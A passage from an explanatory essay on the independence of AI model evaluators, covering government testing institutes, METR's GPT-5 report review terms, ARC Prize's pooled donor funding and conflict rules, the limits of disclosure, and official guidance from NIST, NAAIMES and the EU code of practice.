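Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so a developer can't punish either by taking its business elsewhere. But both have relied on developers' cooperation to test models before release. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. A developer can end a voluntary agreement, though a law could make access compulsory.

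Governments also have their own interests. CAISI's areas of focus include encouraging the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). An institute with those goals has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it might have a reason to favour both over DeepSeek. That doesn't make its tests wrong, but it does mean outsiders should be able to check its comparisons of American and Chinese models, which is difficult if the questions are secret.

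CAISI also develops its methods with the industry it tests. According to NIST, it brought together foreign institutes, companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice in automated testing. The companies know a great deal about how such tests go wrong, but they also have a stake in what they would be expected to do under the guidance.

METR, the non-profit funded by donations, has had to give up some control in exchange for information. It disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. This gave OpenAI more power than SecureBio gives developers by letting them see its reports in advance. METR deserves credit for disclosing the condition, but readers can't know how the report would have read without it.

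A tester can avoid such terms by waiting until a model is on sale and paying for it like any other customer. It can then publish what it likes, but its results arrive after the launch. Small organisations that do this may also have to test fewer models, because they pay full price for each one.

### Funding that no single developer controls

A testing organization can take money from several developers at once. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced donations from five AI companies to help build ARC-AGI-3. If the five gave equal amounts, losing one would cut their combined contribution by 20%, while losing a sole sponsor could end the project. ARC Prize says donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over methods or publication dates.

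Its staff and board members must also disclose any shares in a company whose models it tests, along with any advisory roles or past or pending jobs there, and stay out of decisions about that company. This would cover the kind of job talks that METR's checklist missed. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not each result.

Pooling doesn't remove interests that all the donors share, such as a wish for tests that make AI look impressive. But ARC-AGI-3 did not make AI look impressive at first. In July 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 0.32% on it and GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, so the foundation will need money to build another test.

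*Benchmarking is Broken* suggests combining modest submission fees with public funding, and names NIST and MLCommons as possible hosts. By a rough calculation, the 20,000 hours of work for a fresh 500-task test would cost $2 million at $100 an hour. Twenty developers could cover this with $100,000 each, which a large company could easily afford but most university groups could not. Public money could cover the university groups' share. The host would also need reserves to survive if several developers left together after a bad result.

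### What disclosure can fix

Disclosure takes very little effort and helps readers see where to be careful, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Even if Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's involvement when it announced FrontierMath, OpenAI would still have had the solutions.

Readers may also be unable to correct for a bias they know about. If a developer discloses that its own model graded the answers, readers still can't tell how many points to subtract, because self-preference varies widely between models. A second set of grades from an unrelated model would be much more useful than the disclosure alone.

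Epoch AI publishes a list of its partners, and ARC Prize a list of its donors. These lists are more useful when a rule depends on them, such as ARC Prize's rule that people with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about its tests. Without such a rule, a tester can disclose a serious conflict of interest and change nothing in response.

### Official guidance so far

Official guidance covers how to run a test more than who should run it. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version. NIST wrote it for developers as well as outside evaluators, so a company could follow every practice in it while testing its own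 model.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its own guidance in July 2026. The guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves the problems specific to testing AI agents to other documents, including NIST's draft, although a developer's choice of harness can matter most in agent tests.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on who does the testing. Companies that choose to sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine their most advanced models for severe risks. They are exempt in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code and the new Illinois audit law are both about safety, so neither requires a developer to have an outsider confirm the coding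 or mathematics scores in its launch announcement.
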